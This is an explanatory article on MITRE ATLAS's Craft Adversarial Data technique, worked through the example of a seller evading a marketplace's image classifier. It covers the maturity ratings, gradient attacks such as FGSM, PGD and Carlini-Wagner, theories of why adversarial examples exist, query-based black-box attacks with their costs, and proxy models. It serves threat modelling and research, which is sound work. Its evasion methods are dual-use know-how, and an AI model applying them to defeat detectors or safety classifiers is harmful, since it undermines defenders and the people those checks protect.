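ATLAS can still give the impression of a timeline. In the data file, each tactic has a position from 1 to 16. Reconnaissance is first, AI Model Access fourth, AI Attack Staging thirteenth and Impact last, which is roughly the order in which one would tell the story of an attack. But MITRE's own descriptions break this order several times:

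- A malware author crafts a file (position 13) to get past an AI-based detector, which MITRE describes as a form of Defense Evasion (position 8).
- A fraudster generates a deepfake (position 13) to pass a face check and so gain Initial Access (position 3).
- A thief copies a model out of a company's network, which is Exfiltration (position 15), and then crafts inputs against it at home (position 13).

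In one real operation, Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. It combined ordinary intrusion methods, such as using a valid account and stealing data, with evasion inputs that it developed both offline and online. The ATLAS matrix catalogues attackers' aims, so analysts can use it to label each thing an attacker did, but they have to establish the order from the evidence.

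One action may also need several labels. For example, an attacker might print a pattern on a T-shirt to confuse a camera. Designing the pattern is crafting, wearing the shirt in front of the camera is Physical Environment Access, and MITRE has a separate entry, Physical Countermeasures (AML.T0008.003), for acquiring or making such objects. Two analysts could easily count different numbers of techniques in the same incident.

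### The five sub-techniques

The sub-techniques differ mainly in the access they require for crafting, which the table below lists. In every case the attacker also needs a way to deliver the finished input.

| Sub-technique | Access needed for crafting | Maturity rating |
|---|---|---|
| White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) | Full access to the target model | Demonstrated |
| Black-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.001) | The ability to send the target inputs and see its outputs | Demonstrated |
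| Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002) | Full access to one or more proxy models that resemble the target | Demonstrated |
| Manual Modification (AML.T0043.003) | No set level, though knowledge of the target or feedback from it helps | Realized |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Knowledge of the trigger for a model that somebody has already poisoned | Demonstrated |

MITRE considers white-box optimization the most effective method against the target model. Black-box optimization usually works less well and takes more queries, but it requires much less access. The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the proxy model resembles the target. The attacker may not need any contact with the target while crafting the data, but building the proxy from the target's outputs can require a great deal of contact beforehand.

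The same difference appears in the records for proxy models. MITRE lists three sources: training a proxy on data and other material the attacker has gathered, copying the target by querying it, and using a ready-made model. A seller who downloads a public animal classifier does almost no work and alerts nobody, but has little assurance that it makes the same mistakes as the marketplace's classifier. A copy trained on the target's answers should resemble it more closely, but making one leaves a long log of queries.

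### What the maturity ratings mean

MITRE added the ratings in September 2025 to show how much evidence there is that a technique works. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means a red team or other testers have used it successfully against a realistic AI system. Realized means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Each rating is based on the best evidence available, and one incident is enough for the top rating. A technique that criminals tried once, clumsily, can therefore be rated above one that works almost every time in the laboratory.

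Manual Modification is the only one of the five sub-techniques that MITRE rates Realized. The ratings therefore do not show that attackers in the real world compute perturbations with gradients, as the main record alone might suggest. The main record probably owes its Realized rating to Manual Modification, because MITRE seems to give a technique at least the highest rating among its sub-techniques. For example, Create Proxy AI Model is rated Demonstrated, although one of the three ways to obtain a proxy, using a ready-made model, is only Feasible.

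The same split runs through the rest of the seller's route:

| Technique | Maturity rating |
|---|---|
| AI Model Inference API Access | Realized |
| AI-Enabled Product or Service | Realized |
| Physical Environment Access | Demonstrated |
| Full AI Model Access | Demonstrated |
| Create Proxy AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Craft Adversarial Data | Realized |
| Verify Attack | Demonstrated |
| Evade AI Model | Realized |
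| Erode AI Model Integrity | Realized |

Taken at face value, the ratings show documented real-world use of the short route, in which an attacker uses an ordinary product, changes an input by hand and evades the model. The proxy and the separate check are supported only by tests and exercises. Attackers may well prefer the short route, since it requires fewer resources and no expertise. But the ratings could look the same if some attackers did use proxies, because they would do so on their own machines, and an investigator who later found the crafted file might be unable to tell how they had made it. A low rating is therefore weaker evidence of absence for an offline step than for one that defenders would normally notice.

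Some ratings are also hard to reconcile. MITRE's description of Manual Modification includes trial and error until the attacker can verify that an input works. If real attackers have worked that way, they have also verified their attacks, yet Verify Attack is rated only Demonstrated. Resource-Intensive Queries is rated only Feasible, although Shumailov and colleagues slowed Microsoft's commercial translator with sponge examples in 2020, which sounds like a test against a realistic system. MITRE created that sub-technique only in March 2026 and may still raise its rating.

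MITRE sorts its case studies into exercises and incidents, a distinction close to the one between Demonstrated and Realized. Of the first thirteen in the catalogue, nine are exercises and four are incidents. In one of the incidents, an outside researcher found that anyone could register for an account on the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company. The repository also exposed training data. MITRE warns that a bad actor could have used this to cause misclassifications, but doesn't report that anyone did. A case study can therefore be labelled "Incident" without any criminal having used the technique, so checking who the actor was helps establish whether one did.

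*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, a post on the MITRE website (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), presents the maturity ratings as an aid to setting priorities. Visitors to the ATLAS site can now filter the matrix by maturity to separate emerging threats from mature ones. This is a sensible way to start on a long catalogue, but a company that filtered for Realized techniques alone would keep Craft Adversarial Data and lose four of its five sub-techniques, including every one that relies on an optimization algorithm.

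### From threat matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and other contributors. It took its present name in 2021, according to CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*. The crafting record dates from 13 May 2021, as do the records for proxy models, verification, evasion, erosion and all four kinds of access, so the steps from access to effect are among the oldest parts of the catalogue.

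MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021) lists 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies in the early framework. Fourteen of the tactics came directly from ATT&CK. The July 2026 release also has 16 tactics, but many have been rebuilt. The creation dates in the MITRE file suggest that ATLAS added its own versions of ten ATT&CK tactics in January 2022, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement in October 2025.

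The names changed as well. The 2024 copies of the records that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, keeps online use "ML" where the current records use "AI", as in "Evade ML Model" and "ML Model Access". AI Attack Staging was then called ML Attack Staging. The identification numbers stayed the same, so a search for AML.T0043 will find older reports that a search for the current names might miss.

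By September 2025, when MITRE introduced the maturity ratings, it counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in ATLAS. Growth then sped up. Cunningham and Dotter say Secure AI, a MITRE project with companies including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. The project focused particularly on language models and AI agents, and its first scenarios for practice attacks involved prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a language model reads. Crafting has received less attention. MITRE last modified its record on 27 May 2026, but most other records in the file carry the same date, which suggests a bulk edit rather than a review of the technique.

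ATLAS also moved to monthly releases during this phase. A statement such as "ATLAS rates this technique Demonstrated" can now go out of date within weeks, so anyone who relies on one should note its release. Security teams can load ATLAS data into their own tools because MITRE publishes it in STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, and as layers for the ATT&CK Navigator, a program for annotating the matrix.

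ATT&CK is changing too, and the two frameworks are not always updated together. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. In July, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, which linked to the old ATT&CK entry. In October, MITRE added AI-related techniques to the part of ATT&CK that covers business networks. A team that uses both frameworks may find AI-related behaviour in either one, and cannot assume that tactics with the same name have the same scope.

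MITRE also added the platform labels recently. In the 2024 records that CIRCL keeps, the platform field contains only the word "ATLAS". By July 2026, MITRE was using four labels: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI and Enterprise. Most steps on the seller's route, including proxy models and verification, carry the first three labels. Craft Adversarial Data, all its sub-techniques and Evade AI Model are labelled only Predictive AI. Prompt injection has a separate record, labelled Generative AI and Agentic AI, and MITRE places it under the tactic Execution rather than AI Attack Staging.

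## Crafting with full access to the model

Suppose the marketplace seller has a full copy of the animal classifier and can use what ATLAS calls White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000). The best-known methods, published between 2013 and 2017, all use gradients to search for a perturbation, but they differ in what they optimise, how many steps they take and how small a change they can find.

### The optimisation problem

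Let $x$ be the original photograph, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $L$ the loss. An untargeted attacker with a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

This is the permitted change that makes the classifier do worst on the true label. A targeted attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ and lowers the loss for that label instead:

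$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

In both cases, every pixel must keep a value that an image file can store, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1.

An attacker can also look for the smallest $\delta$ that makes the classifier return $t$. Researchers use this version to measure how far an image lies from the decision boundary. They use the version with a fixed budget to test whether a model withstands changes of a given size.

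A deep network's loss has many separate peaks, and the gradient gives the slope only at the current point. A search that follows the gradient can therefore get stuck on a low peak and miss a perturbation that would have worked.

### L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues started with the smallest-change version in 2013. The condition "the classifier returns $t$" is either true or false, so it has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

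$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$$

The constant $c$ controls how heavily the search penalises distortion. If it is too high, the search barely changes the photograph and the label stays the same, while a value that is too low produces the target label but changes the photograph more than necessary. The researchers therefore solved the problem for different values of $c$, each time with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing. The search was slow, but the perturbations that made AlexNet classify images as "ostrich" had an average distortion of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

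Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy reduced it to one step in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x'$ is the crafted image and $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with one entry per pixel. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 if darkening it does. Every pixel then moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This suits an $\ell_\infty$ budget because a large change to one pixel does not limit how much the others can change. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient for the label $t$ and subtracts the step.

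The 2014 results showed that an attack needed little computation. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, a neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of the crafted images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, misclassified 87.15 percent at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The method also made GoogLeNet, a much larger network, change its label for a photograph at $\varepsilon = 0.007$, roughly the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record.

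### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such a crude step works. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and a positive score means "tortoise". The seller's photograph scores 0.4.

The seller lowers each input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$, but all 1,000 changes together lower it by 0.5. The new score is −0.1, so the label flips.

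If the seller chooses the signs at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical change in the score is the standard deviation of the sum, $0.0005 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$. Each input moves as far as before, but flipping the label would take a change of about 25 standard deviations. This is why the random noise in Szegedy and colleagues' experiments did so little damage.

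In general, for $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, aligned changes shift the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Random changes shift it by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$ when the weights are of similar size. With 10,000 inputs instead of 1,000, the aligned shift would be 5 and the random one 0.05. The attacker's advantage over noise therefore grows with the size of the image. How easy the image is to attack also depends on the clean score. If that score grew in proportion to $n$ too, the attacker would need the same $\varepsilon$ as before.

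For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact perturbation that does the most damage within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this with a linear model that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. The model's error rate rose from 1.6 percent on clean images to 99 percent on images perturbed with $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

### DeepFool

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, even if a fraction of that would have been enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest change in $\ell_2$ distance. For a linear classifier with score $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the shortest way to the decision boundary is a straight line at right angles to it:

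$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

In the example above, this moves each input by 0.008 instead of 0.01 and brings the score to exactly zero. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it as linear around the current image, steps to the predicted boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. If there are many classes, it moves toward the boundary that seems nearest. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2 percent so that the image does not stop on the boundary.

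The table gives the average perturbation size as a percentage of the image size, both measured in $\ell_2$ distance, and the time needed per image.

| Network and images | L-BFGS | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 25%, over 4 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 20%, 0.11 s |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.4%, over 50 s | 12%, 0.18 s | 2.3%, 1.1 s |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet photographs | – | 4.7%, 0.08 s | 0.19%, 0.8 s |

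DeepFool's main advantage over L-BFGS was speed. The comparison with FGSM overstates DeepFool's advantage because FGSM is designed for $\ell_\infty$ distance, and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single $\varepsilon$ large enough to fool the network on 90 percent of the images, which was more than many of them needed. Still, using FGSM to estimate GoogLeNet's distance from its decision boundary would have given a figure about 25 times too large. DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation either, and in its original form it cannot target a particular label.

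### Carlini and Wagner's attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty approach of L-BFGS and examined each of its parts. They wanted stronger attacks to test a defence that had stopped the existing ones, and they developed a version for each of the $\ell_0$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ distances. The $\ell_2$ version minimises

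$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, before the softmax. The term inside the brackets is the strongest other class's lead over the target. If "tortoise" scores 5.0 and the target, "cat", scores 3.2, the lead is 1.8, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the target's score must then rise above the others. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops at the decision boundary, while a higher value produces a more confident mistake, which is more likely to transfer to another model.

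Carlini and Wagner compared seven ways of expressing the goal. On handwritten digits, the ordinary training loss, which earlier attacks had used, required about a quarter more distortion than the lead in raw scores. They attributed this to the softmax. Near the original image, the target's probability is almost zero and small changes barely affect it, but it rises steeply near the boundary. In their measurements, the slope increased from about one millionth to one half. A value of $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, and the search moves quickly towards the target label without limiting distortion. The raw scores change much more evenly.

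Carlini and Wagner also changed how the search keeps pixels within range. Earlier methods clipped pixel values to between 0 and 1, which can interfere with the optimiser or leave it stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as $x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every value of $w_i$, and let the optimiser adjust $w_i$ freely. Their perturbations were so small that rounding pixels to the whole brightness steps stored in image files could undo part of the attack. When that happened, they adjusted one pixel at a time until the attack worked again.

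On 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception v3 had classified correctly, the researchers' three attacks always succeeded. For untargeted attacks, the average $\ell_2$ distortion was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. In $\ell_\infty$ distance, their untargeted attack and FGSM both needed an average change of 0.004, about one brightness step. When the researchers chose the wrong label at random, FGSM succeeded on only 2 percent of the images, even after they tried different values of $\varepsilon$, while their attack succeeded on all of them with an average change of 0.006. A single step is therefore often enough for a seller who wants any label except "tortoise", but a seller who needs "cat" will probably need an iterative method.

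The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image. This slowness matters to a researcher who has to test thousands of images, but hardly matters to a seller with one photograph.

### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, went back to maximising the loss within a fixed budget. Their method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small version of the FGSM step:

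$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. If a step takes the image outside the budget, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns it to the nearest point within the budget. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. The attack recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM moves only in the initial direction.

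Other researchers had already used repeated gradient-sign steps. Mądry and colleagues started the search at a random point within the budget and studied the effect of restarting it many times. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The searches ended at many different peaks in the loss, often far apart, but the peaks had similar heights, with no outliers. This suggested that one run usually finds an input nearly as damaging as the best from many runs. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better, though they accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist.

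Against an undefended network, FGSM alone can be enough. It reduced the accuracy of one digit classifier from 99.2 to 6.4 percent. PGD's extra steps made a difference on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The network classified 87.3 percent of clean images correctly, 56.1 percent of FGSM images, 50.0 percent after seven steps of PGD and 45.8 percent after twenty. A test with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Thirty steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss left accuracy at 46.8 percent, so the choice of loss made little difference on this network. Researchers still evaluate models with PGD, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies the paths its searches take.

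### Why adversarial examples exist

None of these methods requires knowing why a network has adversarial inputs, because the gradient is enough to find them. Researchers still disagree about the cause, which affects whether better training could remove these inputs.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets" scattered among ordinary images like rational numbers among the reals, which would explain why random noise rarely finds them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* offers the simpler explanation that networks behave almost linearly around an image, so small aligned changes add up as they do in the example with 1,000 inputs. Designers favour near-linear components because they make networks easier to train. In one experiment, as the researchers moved an image further along the FGSM direction, the raw scores changed in nearly straight lines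 and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of distances, which is hard to reconcile with tiny pockets. Carlini and Wagner also found that the target's raw score rose almost linearly along the line from an original image to its adversarial version.

Radial basis function networks are far from linear because they respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. One such network still misclassified 55.4 percent of FGSM images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent.

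Linearity is probably only part of the explanation. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. In a linear model, such a perturbation would lower the loss. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reviews a 2016 objection by Tanay and Griffin, who attributed the problem to tilted decision boundaries. Photographs of animals vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can separate the training photographs correctly and still pass very close to them along a direction in which they hardly vary, because nothing in the training data penalises this.

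The linear account also doesn't explain why training gives a network these particular weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the weights reflect real patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as a function $\phi$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = -1$ and $y = +1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of $y\,\phi(x)$ is positive. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to every image. The outline of a tortoise's shell might be robust, whereas a faint texture might predict the label equally well but be easy to reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it encourages the network to use both kinds of feature.

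To test this, the researchers took each CIFAR-10 training image, chose a new label at random, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier return that label. They stored the altered image under the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so to a person nearly the whole collection seemed mislabelled. A new network trained on this collection gave the true label for 63.3 percent of unaltered test images, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that a network can use to recognise real cats.

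One objection is that some robust features may have leaked into the perturbations, and the researcher Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. A second version of the experiment largely answers this objection. In this version, the new label depended on the old one, so all dogs might be relabeled as cats, for instance. Anything the network learned from the visible dog would then lower its test accuracy, yet it still reached 43.7 percent.

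Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a model that already resisted perturbations. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable resistance. When they rebuilt the images using an ordinary model, the network trained on them had almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

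Later work has narrowed the claim but not overturned it. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features therefore cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that non-robust features taken from classifiers were largely useless to networks trained without labels, and describes them as shortcuts specific to one way of learning. This weakens the idea that non-robust features are general properties of images, but the marketplace's classifier learned from labels and could well rely on such shortcuts.

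The features are not necessarily alien to people, either. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, cites an experiment in which people guessed a computer's wrong labels at rates well above chance for most of the adversarial images they saw.

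A newer explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. The features overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Ordinary images contain few features at a time, so this interference stays small. An attacker, however, can slightly activate many features that each add a little to the one the attacker wants. These small effects add up as in the linear example, but inside the network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced superposition.

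Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence for ResNet18, a real image network. They found that sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into separate features, worked better on versions of the network that resisted attacks. They could not show that superposition caused the vulnerability there, because nobody could directly change the amount of superposition in a real network. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) likewise showed in artificial settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples. They present this explanation as a complement to those based on the data.

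Gorton and Lewis say there is no consensus on the basic mechanism, and papers from 2026 propose more explanations. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* attributes adversarial examples to the high dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to one concept. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists boundary geometry, non-robust features and local linearity, then looks for another source in directions that barely affect a network's intermediate layers. Several of these explanations could be true together. Local linearity explains how small changes add up, non-robust features explain why training produces the weights that make them add up, and superposition explains how the effect passes through the layers.

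### One perturbation for many images

The methods above compute a new perturbation for every photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether one perturbation could work on most photographs. They looked for a single $v$ that satisfies

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \rho$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget, $P$ is the probability over natural images, and $\rho$ is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current $v$ does not change an image's label, DeepFool finds the smallest addition that does. The algorithm adds it to $v$, shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget, and moves on to the next image. After several passes through the set, $v$ changes the labels of most of its images.

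The researchers computed the perturbation from 10,000 training images, allowing each pixel to change by up to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then added it to 50,000 images that they had not used to compute it. It changed the label of 77.8 to 93.7 percent of them, depending on which of six networks they attacked. Even a perturbation computed from only 500 images, too few to include one from each of the 1,000 classes that GoogLeNet distinguishes, changed more than 30 percent of that network's labels. These rates count all changed labels, including those of some images that the network had already misclassified.

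The seller would therefore need the stolen model only once. The seller, or anyone else with the perturbation, could then add it to new photographs without computing a gradient. The perturbations also worked to some extent on networks other than the one they came from. However, the algorithm does not target a particular wrong label. GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed images to a few dominant classes, which the researchers thought might occupy large regions of the space of images.

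Universal perturbations also show that the decision boundaries near different photographs run in related directions, since otherwise no single small change could cross most of them. There is more than one shared direction, because reshuffling the training images produced clearly different perturbations that also worked.

In 2025 and 2026, much of the research moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take images and text and usually answer in text. *LAMP* (2026) develops universal perturbations for models that compare several images at once. Its attack on one such model, Mantis-CLIP, succeeded 70.23 percent of the time despite a published defence. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines a universal image perturbation with a universal word substitution. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimises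 an image perturbation and a prompt change together. Neither of these last two attacks needs full access to the target, because the first uses a proxy model and the second uses queries.

Success is harder to define for these models than for a classifier because an answer can change in many ways, most of which may be useless to the attacker. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores disruption of the model's answer separately from injection of the content the attacker wanted, across 6,615 pairs of responses. Disruption could be enough for a seller who only needs the model to describe a tortoise incorrectly, but a seller who needs it to describe a cat instead would need injection.

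## Crafting through queries or a proxy model

A marketplace seller is unlikely to obtain the classifier itself, but two ATLAS sub-techniques do not require it. In Black-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.001), the attacker sends altered images to the target and uses its outputs to decide what to change next. In Black-Box Transfer (AML.T0043.002), the attacker applies gradient methods to a proxy model instead.

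### Estimating a gradient from scores

The NIST (2025) taxonomy divides query attacks by what the model returns. Score-based attacks use the model's scores, and decision-based attacks use only the final label.

Suppose the web service gives a photograph a score of 0.9000 for "tortoise". The seller brightens one pixel very slightly, sends the photograph again and gets 0.8999, so brightening that pixel helps. Zeroth-order optimisation turns such comparisons into an estimate of the gradient:

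$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th number in the image, and $h$ is a small step. Each number takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, so estimating one gradient takes about 300,000 queries. An iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) estimate in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that earlier targeted attacks on classifiers of ordinary photographs needed on the order of millions of queries.

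They proposed using natural evolution strategies (NES), which change all the numbers at once. The attacker adds a pattern of random noise $u$ to the image and sends it, then subtracts the same pattern and sends that version too. The difference between the two scores gives the slope in the direction of $u$. The attacker repeats this with $m$ patterns, weights each one by its slope, and takes the average:

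$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[F(x+\sigma u_j) - F(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j$$

Here $F$ is the score the attacker wants to raise, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The attacker then takes a PGD step with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

With few patterns, the estimate is poor but needs very few queries. For a linear classifier with 150,528 inputs, 50 patterns take 100 queries, and the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{50/150{,}528} \approx 0.018$, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. A step along this estimate makes about 1.8 percent as much progress as an equally long step along the true gradient, but uses about one three-thousandth of the queries, so it makes roughly 55 times as much progress per query. The errors in successive estimates also tend to cancel out, for the same reason that random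 noise does little damage to a classifier.

An attacker can craft adversarial images without using the model's gradients. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) described a method that picks a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones, tries adding it to the image or subtracting it, and keeps the change if the model's score moves toward the attacker's goal. They tested it on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images.

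### When the model returns only a label

Without scores, the attacker sees only the model's label. Almost any small change to a photograph of a tortoise leaves that label at "tortoise", so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the image closer to a wrong label. Decision-based attacks therefore usually start with an image that the model already labels as something else and move it towards the original photograph.

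The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, does this with a random walk. The seller might start with a picture of a frog. At each step, the algorithm makes a small random change that tends to bring the picture closer to the tortoise photograph, then queries the classifier. It keeps the change if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. Eventually the picture looks like the tortoise but lies just on the frog side of the classifier's decision boundary.

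HopSkipJump, from 2020, extracts more information from each answer. Small changes can alter the label close to the boundary, so the attacker sends many noisy copies of the current picture. On average, the noise patterns that leave the label at "frog" point away from the tortoise region, and those that bring back "tortoise" point into it. Subtracting the second average from the first gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. The algorithm takes a larger step in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats.

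Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and checking how often the model still gave the label they wanted. An image well inside the region the model labels "frog" keeps that label under most of the noise, while one near the edge often loses it. The fraction of noisy copies that keep the label therefore behaves like a confidence score, which NES can then raise.

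Decision-based attacks work poorly for the marketplace seller if the only way to query the classifier is to upload listings. Near the decision boundary, the classifier labels roughly half of the noisy copies "tortoise", and the marketplace sends each of those to a human reviewer. The seller would do better with an account on the web service.

### How many queries an attack takes

To measure the value of each kind of information, Ilyas and colleagues attacked the Inception v3 network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. They chose a target label at random for each photograph and counted only that label as a success. They used 1,000 photographs, or 100 for the label-only attack. The last column below shows the cost at $2.40 per 1,000 queries, a price they quote for a commercial filter for explicit images.

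| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per image | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the attacker could see all the scores, the median attack took less than 4 percent of the queries needed to estimate the gradient of a 224 by 224 image once, one number at a time. When the scores were hidden, the attack took more than 200 times as many queries but still usually worked.

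Ilyas and colleagues also made Google Cloud Vision return a label they had chosen. This was harder than attacking Inception v3 because Google did not publish the list of possible labels, and the service returned only some of the top ones, with scores that did not add up to one. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the sample image Ilyas and colleagues provided took about 20,000 queries, with a perturbation budget of 0.1. The image shows that the attack can work, but one example is too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

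NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It cites one paper for this figure, on a method that uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each query from a statistical model of earlier answers. NIST does not give the perturbation budget or say whether the attacks were targeted. If they were untargeted, comparing them with the 11,550 queries above would exaggerate the progress. The lower figure is the relevant one for the tortoise seller, who would accept any wrong label.

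### Obtaining a proxy model

The hard part of a transfer attack is finding a good proxy. An attacker who cannot download one has to train one, and neural networks usually need many labelled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* that an attacker can get these labels by querying the target.

Papernot and colleagues collected a few images of the kind the target handles, used the target to label them, and trained a small proxy network on the labeled images. For each image, they then computed the direction in which the proxy's output changed fastest, shifted a copy of the image slightly in that direction, and used the target to label the copy. This produced the training images that revealed the most about the target's decision boundaries. Each round doubled the training set. Querying the target with random noise had not worked,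 probably because noise looks nothing like real inputs. NIST describes the queries as score-based, but the attack used only labels.

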